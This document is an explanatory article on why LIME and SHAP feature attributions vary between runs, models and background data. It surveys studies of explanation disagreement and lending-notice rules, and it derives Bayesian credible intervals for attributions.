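# Reporting uncertainty in feature attributions instead of a single explanation

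## What a feature attribution is and why one prediction gets several

A feature attribution is a list of numbers giving how much each input feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these lists to justify automated decisions, usually by quoting the few features with the largest numbers. Computing the list twice for the same prediction can produce two different justifications. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a credit-risk classifier rejects. In the first run, the top three features are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. In a second run, on the same trained model and the same application, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The two sets have no feature in common, although the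 model predicted the same outcome both times with high confidence.

The explanation in Alice's case came from SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, along with LIME. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, counted over 6 million downloads of the SHAP software package and over 350,000 of LIME's in thirty days. Both methods can treat the model as a black box, computing the attribution from the inputs they send it and the outputs it returns.

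### How LIME and SHAP compute an attribution

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) came first, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes perturbations, which are copies of the input with some features removed, and runs the model on each one. It weights each copy by its proximity to the original, so that closer copies count more, then fits a linear model to the weighted predictions using a limited number of features. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. With 5,000 perturbations, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

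The analyst chooses the number of perturbations, the measure of distance and how fast the weights fall with distance, and LIME draws the perturbed copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". But Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) write in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* that several runs on the same input with the same settings may give vastly different explanations.

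SHAP borrows its definition of a contribution from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Write F for the set of all features and v(S) for the model's average output when only the features in the subset S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

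$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to the subset S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the sum is the average marginal contribution of i over all orderings.

In an invented example, a model predicts an applicant's probability of default from two features, debt and income. The model's average output is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only debt known, and 0.40 with only income known. With both known, the output is 0.80, which is the actual prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each of the two orderings, weighted equally. Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. Income adds 0.10 if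 it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the gap between the average output and the prediction. Shapley values always sum to this gap, but LIME's coefficients generally do not.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so computing v(S) requires substitute values for the features treated as absent. These values usually come from background data, which are rows from the dataset. The software fills in the missing values from each row in turn and averages the model's outputs. Suppose a second set of background rows, drawn at random from the same data, gives 0.40 for debt alone and 0.50 for income alone, with the other two figures unchanged. Debt now gets 0.20 and income 0.30, which reverses their order even though the model and the applicant are the same.

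Using every row and every subset would avoid the random draw, but the computation grows quickly with the number of features. With d features, each Shapley value is an average over 2^(d−1) subsets. That is 2 in the example above, 32,768 for the 16 features in Alice's case and more than 500 million for 30 features, and each subset requires a prediction for every background row. Software therefore samples rows and subsets. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee designed to work with any model, evaluates some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, much as LIME does. Unlike LIME's weights, its weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when every subset is included. Hwang and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 subsets and 100 background rows, and a single pass over 9,000 borrowers in one of their datasets still took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

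Sampling accounts for only some of the conflicts between explanations. Every method has a target quantity, the exact number it estimates, which depends on the model, the background data and the definition of a contribution. LIME's target is a slope in a local linear fit, and SHAP's is a share of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. Alice's two runs, however, estimated the same quantity, so at least one of them ranked the features in the wrong order.

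### Intervals, coverage and the many models that fit

The bootstrap is one long-standing statistical method for reporting how much an estimate might vary. An analyst with a dataset of 1,000 loan records draws 1,000 records from it with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats the whole analysis on the new set. The analyst does this a few hundred times, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which records happened to be in the data.

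The usual way to summarise such movement is with a credible interval or a confidence interval. A credible interval contains the target quantity with a stated probability, given a Bayesian model and the data. Slack and colleagues describe it as a 95% chance that the feature's importance lies within the range. The guarantee for a confidence interval applies to the procedure used to compute it. If one repeatedly drew new samples and computed a 95% interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the target.

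Either kind of interval can fail in practice. Coverage measures this as the share of cases in which the intervals contain the target quantity. If a lender computes exact Shapley values for 100 applicants and finds that its supposed 95% intervals contain them for only 80, the coverage is 80% and the intervals are too narrow. This result applies only to that target. An interval around Alice's SHAP values for one trained classifier gives no information about the values another classifier trained on the same records would produce.

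That other classifier matters because several models usually fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman made this point well before LIME or SHAP existed. Breiman (2001) imagined an analyst with 30 variables who wants the best linear equation using five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many have an error within 1% of the lowest. In the three equations he wrote out as an illustration, only one variable appears more than once, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2. He had also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

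Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect, after the film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that an analyst in this position cannot determine which model generated the data. The effect also applies to explanations of single predictions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions across 24 datasets, and in 35.4% of the comparisons their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5.

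### How practitioners meet conflicting explanations

People who use attribution methods often see them disagree, and the main evidence on how they respond is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The study began with half-hour interviews of 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, all regular users of attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, 21 had often seen the methods disagree, and 24 thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. The interviewees said methods disagreed when they gave different top features, a different order among those features, opposite signs, or a reversed order for two features of interest, such as salary and credit score.

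Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Too little sampling cannot explain this, because the team ran Kernel SHAP over all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact values, and increased the number of LIME's perturbations until its output settled. On photographs, however, where the features were patches of the image, the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

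The team then surveyed 25 people online (the paper's introduction gives 24) about how they resolve such conflicts. Thirteen were from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and was told to assume that the prediction was correct. In 68% of responses, the participant judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. If anything, the examples understated the disagreement, because the team chose for each pair of methods the defendant on whom the two rankings correlated best, according to the paper's appendix.

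Participants who saw a disagreement were then asked which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered that it depends. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two, they picked it 66.7% of the time. The figure for the least popular method, the gradient multiplied by the input, was 7.0%. Their reasons had little to do with the individual defendant. A third concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, which is a problem because the explanations are meant to reveal when a model has learned something unexpected.

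The study's most prominent figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement between explanations. That is 12 of the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work and answered the closing question. Seven had personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or one with good documentation, and five had no method. The other two would measure how faithfully each explanation tracked the model. This group is too small to estimate a percentage for the profession. The study is better evidence that the problem is familiar and that these users had no agreed procedure for it. It did not test whether choosing the wrong explanation led anyone to a worse decision.

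### One answer or a reported spread

The usual remedy is to remove the disagreement. The easiest way is to pick a favourite method, as half of those 14 did. Others merge the explanations. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) grade LIME, SHAP and a third method on three measures of quality, then combine their rankings with weights based on the grades. *WISCA* (2025) rescales the attributions to a common range before combining them, while *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) breaks many explanations into single claims and keeps those with majority support. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead change the model, adding a term to its training objective that penalises disagreement between two attribution methods. On one housing dataset, this raised the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same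 order from 87% to 96%, but slightly reduced accuracy. They concede that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable.

Whether it is valid to average attributions depends on what varies between them. Averaging many SHAP runs on Alice's application is sound because the runs estimate the same quantity and their errors tend to cancel. LIME and SHAP have no such shared quantity for their average to estimate. An average over several classifiers doesn't describe any particular one, including the one that refused her. If half the good models rely heavily on income and half ignore it, the mean shows a moderate reliance that may not match any model's.

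The alternative is to report the spread and make no claim where the evidence is divided. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a range for a variable's importance over all well-performing models of a chosen kind. Laberge and colleagues, in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), propose a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked because good models order them differently. For the invented applicant above, such a report would show that debt and income each raised the predicted risk by between 0.20 and 0.30, but would not rank them. It would contain less information than either single explanation, but both sets of background rows would support all of it.

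A single explanation can still be more useful to a refused applicant, who wants to know what to change and can act more easily on three named features than on sixteen overlapping ranges. US law requires something similar. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number but states that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful". The Bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but the three primary changes that the law firm Steptoe lists in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* do not affect these notices.

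The same commentary allows various methods of choosing the reasons and describes two for lenders that use a scoring system. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 25 points for credit history and 10 for income, while people who barely passed average 40 and 30, and all applicants average 50 and 30. The larger shortfall is in income under the first method and in credit history under the second. Either notice would be acceptable, and an applicant who receives one has no way of knowing that the lender could have given the other.

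A lender could try to satisfy both sides by computing the spread privately and sending out only the reasons that are stable across runs. In Alice's case, however, no feature made the top three in both runs, so applying this rule strictly would leave her notice blank, and the regulation requires reasons. The lender would have to use more computation until the runs gave consistent results, or make a weaker statement than a top three.

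## Finding out what makes the attributions vary

More computation would settle a disagreement like Alice's only if random sampling caused it. Two lists of reasons can also differ because the lender retrained the model, compared the applicant with a different group of people, recorded an income wrongly or switched from SHAP to LIME. An analyst can find out which of these matters by changing one at a time and recomputing the attributions several times.

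| Source of variation | What stays the same | What changes | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation sampling | Model, input, method, settings | The random copies of the input (LIME) or subsets of features (SHAP) | Error from limited computation |
| Background rows | Model, input, method, the population that supplies the rows | Which rows the software draws | Error from limited computation |
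| Background population | Model, input, method | The group that serves as the comparison | Answers to different questions |
| Training seed | Training data, type of model, input, method | Starting weights and other random choices in training | Dependence on chance in training |
| Training data | Type of model, input, method | The records from which the model learns | Dependence on the particular records available |
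| Choice among good models | Training data, input, method | The type of model | What the data leave undecided |
| Measurement error | Model, method | The input's values, within their margin of error | Dependence on imprecise facts |
| Missing values | The recorded values, type of model, method | The guesses that fill the gaps | Dependence on guesswork |
| Choice of method | Model, input | LIME, SHAP or another method | Different definitions of a contribution |

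### Changing one thing at a time

Perturbation sampling is the easiest source to isolate, because the analyst only has to run the explanation again. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to images, keeps the image, classifier, division into regions and all settings the same, and draws new perturbations for each run. It then averages the rank correlation between the regions' scores over all pairs of runs. An average of 1 means that every run ranked the regions in the same order. In *S-LIME* (2021), repeated runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using the same random forest of 500 trees, put even the top three features in different orders. More perturbations would help, but it is hard to know how many are enough without repeating the runs.

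Fixing the random seed makes LIME draw the same perturbations every time, as *Green LIME* (2025) notes. The explanation becomes reproducible but no more accurate, since each run repeats the same sampling error. The Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP instead give each attribution an interval that reflects this error.

LIME's attributions can also vary with its settings. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) tests the effects of the number of perturbations and their distance from the input separately from the effect of rerunning LIME. Using more perturbations gives a better estimate of the same slope, but drawing them from a wider area gives the slope over that wider area, which may be different.

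Isolating the effect of the training seed requires retraining the model on the same data with different seeds. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) retrained neural networks after changing only the seed or only one training record. On German Credit, the loan dataset that includes Alice, models of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. The attributions were gradients, which measure how steeply the model's score changes with each feature. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for speech. Models from separate training runs made the same prediction on the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed poorly.

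Black and colleagues also proved that a classifier's decisions place almost no limit on its gradients. Suppose a classifier approves an applicant when its score is above zero. We can build a second classifier from an unrelated function by adding a constant large enough to make it positive wherever the first classifier approves, and subtracting a constant large enough to make it negative wherever the first refuses. Both classifiers then make the same decisions. But adding or subtracting a constant does not change a function's slope, so the second classifier has the gradients of the unrelated function except near the boundary between approval and refusal.

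To measure the effect of the training data, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, randomly split each dataset into training and test sets 100 times. They studied global importance, sometimes by summing the attributions for single predictions. The rankings were less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. On one genomic dataset, the average overlap between rankings across splits was above 0.9 for one method and below 0.3 for all the others. A global ranking can also change with the set of predictions that the analyst explains. *φ-Table* (2025) lists this source of variation alongside perturbations, background rows and fitted models.

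The choice among good models can matter even when the training data are identical. When Thackshanaramana trained every model on the same split, pairs of models from the same class ranked the features identically, but tree-based and linear models had rank correlations near or below 0.5. In one case, both types of model rated a defendant high-risk. The tree-based model gave prior convictions as the main factor, and the linear model gave age. The reason lies in what each type of model can represent. For a linear model, the Shapley value of feature j is

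$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where w_j is the feature's weight, x_j its value for this person and x̄_j its average in the background data. No other feature appears in the formula. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn the product, but a linear model has to approximate it by spreading weight over the two features and others correlated with them. Thackshanaramana proves that more data will not close the gap when the true relationship contains such an interaction. The perfect agreement within a class does not extend to all neural networks, given what Black and colleagues found when they changed only the seed.

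Attributions can vary because the facts about a person were measured imprecisely. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, kept the model fixed and added varying amounts of random noise to its inputs. They expected the spread of the attributions to shrink in proportion to the noise. With LIME and Kernel SHAP, the spread stopped shrinking at a certain level because the methods' own sampling kept changing the results. An analyst who wants to know how much an imprecise income figure matters should therefore first rerun the explanation on the unchanged input to measure the variation caused by sampling. Only the variation beyond that level comes from the income figure.

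A missing value is an extreme case, because software usually fills the gap with a guess. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, removed 40% of the values in a wine-quality dataset and replaced them with each column's average. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of the leading feature, alcohol, fell drastically. Filling the gaps several times with different plausible values, and repeating the analysis each time, makes the result reflect the uncertainty about the guesses.

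Researchers often sort these sources of variation into aleatoric uncertainty, meaning irreducible noise, and epistemic uncertainty, meaning lack of knowledge, but they disagree about which sources belong in which category. *UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) classifies the randomness in growing trees from a fixed dataset as aleatoric, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues treat the variation from training different models on one dataset as epistemic. Stating what changed between the runs is clearer than using these labels.

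### Noise and changes of question

When every run estimates the same quantity, variation between runs is noise, and more computation reduces it. Background data can add noise or change the quantity being estimated. If the software draws a new sample of 100 rows from all applicants for each run, every run estimates the attribution relative to all applicants, so the differences between runs are noise. If the analyst then restricts the rows to people who repaid their loans, the quantity changes, and drawing more rows won't remove the difference between the two results.

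*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a linear model that adds up its inputs. With a background of zeros, each feature's Shapley value equals the feature's own value, so a feature with the value 3 gets 3. With a background of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average is about 5, and the same feature gets about −2. Both Shapley values are correct, but the first is relative to zero and the second is relative to a typical row.

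In lending, *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains the prediction for one defaulting borrower against three backgrounds (all applicants, those who defaulted and those who repaid) and gets a different set of SHAP values for each. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to match the contrast the explanation is meant to draw. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her when it accepted others needs a background of accepted applicants. If the background is the whole training set instead, a feature may appear to have helped her only because her value is better than an average that includes many refused applicants.

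The way the software fills in absent features also affects the target. Suppose income is known and savings are absent. The software can draw savings from any row, or only from rows with a similar income. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that this choice profoundly affects the Shapley values when features are strongly correlated. The software can also use the savings that would result from changing the person's income, which requires assumptions about cause and effect. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) calls each of these three options "the right answer to a different question".

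LIME, SHAP and gradient methods don't estimate the same quantity, and the analyst chose them rather than drawing them at random, so a band from their lowest to their highest value is not a probability interval. Adding a fourth method could double the band's width without anyone becoming less certain. The band can still be worth reporting as a range over named methods, preferably alongside each method's value.

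### Explaining one model or learning about the world

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. If Alice asks why this classifier refused her a loan, her question is only about this classifier, so other models the lender might have trained are irrelevant, however accurate. But a researcher who asks whether savings predict default among borrowers in general is using the model as an estimate made from limited data, and its errors carry over into any conclusions the researcher draws from it.

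They illustrate the difference with an imaginary researcher, Laura, and real data from Portuguese schools. Laura trains a neural network to predict mathematics grades and uses it to plot how the expected mathematics grade changes with the grade in Portuguese. She can draw two 95% bands around the curve. One accounts only for the limited data used to compute the curve, with the network held fixed. The other, which is much wider, also accounts for the different networks that other training samples would have produced. For Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17, where there are few students, the true curve may be far from her estimate.

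If Laura used the narrow band to make a claim about students, she would overstate what she knows. Golchian and Wright make the same criticism of intervals computed with the model held fixed when the question is about the process behind the data. But the wider band is valid only if the learning algorithm is right on average across training sets, which nobody can test. The usual way to compute the wider band is to refit the model many times on resampled records.

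### Repeated SHAP runs on four datasets

In the study that opened with Alice's case, Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary between runs. To separate the effect of the background rows from the effect of training, they changed either the explainer seed, which controls the draw of background rows, or the model seed, which controls training, and kept the other fixed. They made five runs of each kind, which gives ten pairs of explanations per person. Each run drew 100 background rows, the number that SHAP's tutorials commonly use.

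The test covered two small datasets and two large ones, and five types of model, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Hwang and colleagues compared each pair of explanations in three ways:

- The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers: the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The top-3 Jaccard distance is one minus the number of features that the two top threes share, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 0 for identical sets, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.
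- Rank-biased overlap compares the first feature in each ranking, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and gives more weight to agreement near the top.

To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with distances between randomly generated explanations. For L2, they divided a total attribution of 0.4 randomly among the features, giving most of it to a leading group. For the other two measures, they made both members of each pair by slightly scrambling the same ranking. They varied the settings of these baselines and used the lowest average distance as the threshold.

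The top features changed often, even though the explanations looked stable by the L2 measure, with the share of pairs above the threshold rounding to 0% on every dataset. The results below show these changes for FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows. The last column gives the general pattern across all the models, which has exceptions.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs above the top-3 threshold | Pairs with a different leading feature | Usually the larger source |
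|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | Training |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | Training |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not reported | Explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | Explainer |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment problems, the leading feature differed among the five runs for 67.7% of borrowers, so a second run could easily give an applicant a different main reason. On the two small datasets, the main reason was fairly stable, and most changes were lower in the list.

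The contrast between 0% and 49% is partly due to the thresholds. Changing one feature in the top three is enough to exceed the Jaccard threshold, so the 49% is the share of pairs with different top threes. The L2 threshold is much harder to reach. It is about 0.125 by the paper's formula for the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, while the average run was only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the values computed with all the training rows as background. The attributions did change little, but they were so close together that small changes were enough to reorder them.

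Training may matter more on small datasets because fewer records leave more room for the model to vary, but the experiment does not establish this as the cause. On the large datasets, a lender can reduce the explainer's share of the variation by using more computation. Raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of changed top threes on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced that share to zero.

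The same remedy did not fully work on German Credit. With all 790 training rows as background, 9% to 13% of pairs from the neural networks still had different top threes. Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible feature subsets, and the software's seed did not control which ones it drew. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not attribute all the explainer's variation to the background rows. On the other three datasets, Kernel SHAP could evaluate every subset.

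Their baselines also depend on parameters, and the team picked values that roughly matched the variation they observed. Finding the observed variation near the baseline is therefore less informative. They call the baselines "pragmatic yardsticks" and do not present them as statistical tests. The leading-feature figures are firmer evidence because they don't depend on a baseline.

Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had less stable explanations than those above 0.9 or below 0.1, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the pattern was reversed for several types of model. Alice's predicted probability of being a bad risk was 0.94, yet no two of her five explanations had the same top three features, and the loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. She is unusual, since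 the median applicant in her dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

This limits what a lender can achieve by screening predictions. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding explanations where the model has too little relevant training data to be sure of its prediction. That rule could catch an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, but it would not reliably catch someone like Alice, whose reasons change because several attributions are nearly equal. The lender has to rerun the explanation to find cases like hers.

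### Stability is not correctness

Replacing the random background rows with a summary can make explanations more repeatable. Hwang and colleagues tried K-Means, which groups similar rows and uses the centre of each group. The runs agreed closely with one another, but often not with the explanation based on all the training rows. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-Means explanations had a different top three from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% when the software drew 100 rows at random. The summary defines a slightly different population and therefore a different target. A lender that claims to compare each borrower with all the others would usually get a wrong answer from K-Means, and rerunning it would not reveal the problem.

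Perfect stability can also result from a method's insensitivity. When Chiaburu and colleagues added small amounts of noise to data about cars, two gradient methods gave exactly the same attributions each time, probably because the network's slope was constant over short distances. This result doesn't show whether the attributions would change with a larger error in the input.

Even an accurate estimate of the right target may not serve the user's purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) tested whether attributions help users work out what to change to get a different decision (recourse) and find features a model should not rely on. For neural networks, SHAP did little better than random guessing, as did integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes between a reference input and the actual one. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular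 data, but no method did on images. So a narrow interval around the Shapley value for savings would not tell Alice that saving more would get her the loan. Gan and colleagues treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable interpretation.

### Choosing which variation to report

The choice depends on the question, so an analyst can work through it in this order:

1. Write down the target: the deployed model or a relationship in the world, the comparison group, and the definition of a contribution. If readers could reasonably want different comparison groups or definitions, give a separate answer for each.
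2. Rerun the explanation with the model and the input unchanged, and check the order of the top features as well as the size of the numbers. Add perturbations, subsets or background rows until the order settles. If it does not settle within the budget, report the remaining spread.
3. For a question about one deployed model, add only the uncertainty in the person's data. Vary doubtful values within their margin of error, and compare the spread with that from step 2.
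4. For a question about the world, retrain the model with new seeds and resampled records, try other types of model with similar accuracy, and fill any missing values afresh each time.
5. Label each range with what changed and what stayed the same, for example "five draws of 100 background rows, one trained model".

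## Credible intervals for LIME and SHAP

Rerunning an explanation shows how much its attributions vary, but five runs take five times as much computation as one. Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which estimate this variation from a single run and give each attribution a credible interval. The interval narrows with more perturbations and is wider where a linear fit describes the model poorly.

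For one defendant in the COMPAS data, BayesLIME with 100 perturbations gave overlapping intervals, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 perturbations, the intervals were narrower and "Female" was clearly the most important feature. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory importances at the two settings, and its output did not indicate that the first set was unreliable.

### From a weighted regression to an interval

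LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. Write z for a perturbation, as a list of ones and zeros for the features that are present or absent, and y for the model's output on it. The weight π(z) depends on the distance from the original input in LIME and on the number of features present in Kernel SHAP. The attribution is the list of coefficients φ. Slack and colleagues turn this regression into a probability model:

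$$y = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

The first term adds up the coefficients of the features that are present. The second, ε, is the difference between the model's output and this sum. Its variance is σ² divided by the perturbation's weight, so large errors are less likely on heavily weighted perturbations.

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior for each unknown, which is a probability distribution that describes it before any data arrive. The priors here are

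$$\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Scaled-Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2)$$

The normal prior pulls every coefficient slightly towards zero. The scaled inverse chi-squared distribution is a standard choice for an unknown variance. Its parameter σ₀² is an initial guess at the variance, and n₀ is the number of perturbations the guess counts as. Slack and colleagues set both to 0.000001, so the guess has almost no influence.

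The next step is to multiply the priors by the probability of the observed outputs. Stack the N perturbations as the rows of a matrix Z, the outputs as a vector Y and the weights along the diagonal of a matrix Π. The coefficients then appear only in the expression on the left below, and completing the square gives the expression on the right:

$$(Y - Z\phi)^{\top}\Pi\,(Y - Z\phi) + \phi^{\top}\phi \;=\; (\phi - \hat\phi)^{\top} V^{-1} (\phi - \hat\phi) + N s^2$$

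where

$$V = (Z^{\top}\Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^{\top}\Pi Y, \qquad s^2 = \tfrac{1}{N}\bigl[(Y - Z\hat\phi)^{\top}\Pi\,(Y - Z\hat\phi) + \hat\phi^{\top}\hat\phi\bigr]$$

The right-hand side has the form of a normal distribution for φ. The posterior, meaning the distribution of an unknown once the data are in, is therefore normal for the coefficients:

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, \text{data} \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi, \sigma^2 V)$$

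The posterior for σ² has the same form as its prior. The initial guess, σ₀², is replaced by an average of σ₀² and s², weighted by n₀ and N, and this new guess carries the weight of n₀ + N perturbations. When n₀ is near zero, the new guess is almost exactly s².

Averaging over the possible values of σ² gives each coefficient a Student's t distribution. With 100 or more perturbations, this is close to a normal distribution, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 × s√V_ii, where V_ii is the feature's entry on the diagonal of V. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.20, with V_ii = 0.04 and s² = 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the interval is about 0.16 to 0.24. Four times as many perturbations would reduce V_ii to about 0.01 and narrow the interval to about 0.18 to 0.22.

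Because these formulas are exact, the software can compute the posterior without a long simulation. On one photograph, BayesLIME took 20.3 seconds, while an earlier Bayesian method that relies on simulation took 139.2 seconds.

The intervals are centred on φ̂, the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error plus the small penalty φᵀφ. Slack and colleagues give the same formula for ordinary LIME and Kernel SHAP. With the same perturbations and weights, BayesLIME therefore returns LIME's coefficients and adds an interval centred on each, even when that coefficient is misleading.

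The match is looser for Kernel SHAP. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) write the method without the penalty and require the attributions to sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average output. The regression behind BayesSHAP doesn't have this requirement.

### Uncertain coefficients and a poor linear fit

The posterior describes two kinds of uncertainty. The interval around a coefficient depends on V, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the coefficients become certain with unlimited perturbations. The error variance s² instead converges to the average weighted squared error of the best linear fit, which is the bias of the linear approximation. Slack and colleagues prove both limits.

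They summarise the error term by its probability density at zero, written P(ε = 0), where a higher value means a better fit. Despite the notation, this is not the probability that the explanation is right. It can exceed 1, and is about 4 for s = 0.1 and about 2 for s = 0.2.

In a hypothetical credit model, predicted risk peaks at age 40 and falls equally on both sides. For a 40-year-old applicant, the best straight line through the neighbourhood is flat. With enough perturbations, BayesLIME would give age a coefficient of zero and an interval of almost no width, even though predicted risk changes as age moves in either direction. Only the error term would show that the line fits poorly, so any report of the interval should include the error term next to it.

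In SHAP, by contrast, a large error term can come from interactions between features even when the Shapley values are exact. In the earlier two-feature example, the applicant's debt has a Shapley value of 0.30 and income 0.20. With an average output of 0.30, these values imply outputs of 0.60 when only debt is known and 0.50 when only income is known. The actual outputs were 0.50 and 0.40, so the linear fit is off by 0.10 in both cases because debt and income interact. The Shapley values are still exact because their calculation used all four subsets of the features. BayesSHAP would treat these errors as noise and put an interval around values that contain no sampling error.

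This happens because ε comes from curves and interactions that a linear fit cannot capture. A fixed model returns the same output every time it receives the same perturbation, so these errors behave like noise only while the software samples a small random share of the possible perturbations. By contrast, *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that for an additive model, in which features do not interact, sampled Kernel SHAP is exact once the sample contains enough different subsets to solve the regression.

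### How many more perturbations to buy

An analyst can use the posterior from a small first batch to predict the cost of a narrower interval. If the first batch has S perturbations, the number still needed for a 95% interval is

$$G = \frac{4\,s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S$$

where s² is the average weighted squared error in the first batch, π̄ is the average weight and W is the desired width. The 4 comes from the way LIME draws perturbations. If each feature is present in a random half of them, its column of ones and zeros has a variance of one quarter, and the variance of a regression coefficient is the error variance divided by the total weight times that quarter. This gives 4s²/(π̄N). Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to W and solving for N gives the total number, from which the formula subtracts the S already used.

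Suppose the first 100 perturbations give s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5. For W = 0.1, the total number of perturbations needed is 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.0026), or about 154, so the analyst needs about 54 more. Halving W to 0.05 quadruples the total to about 615, which means about 515 more.

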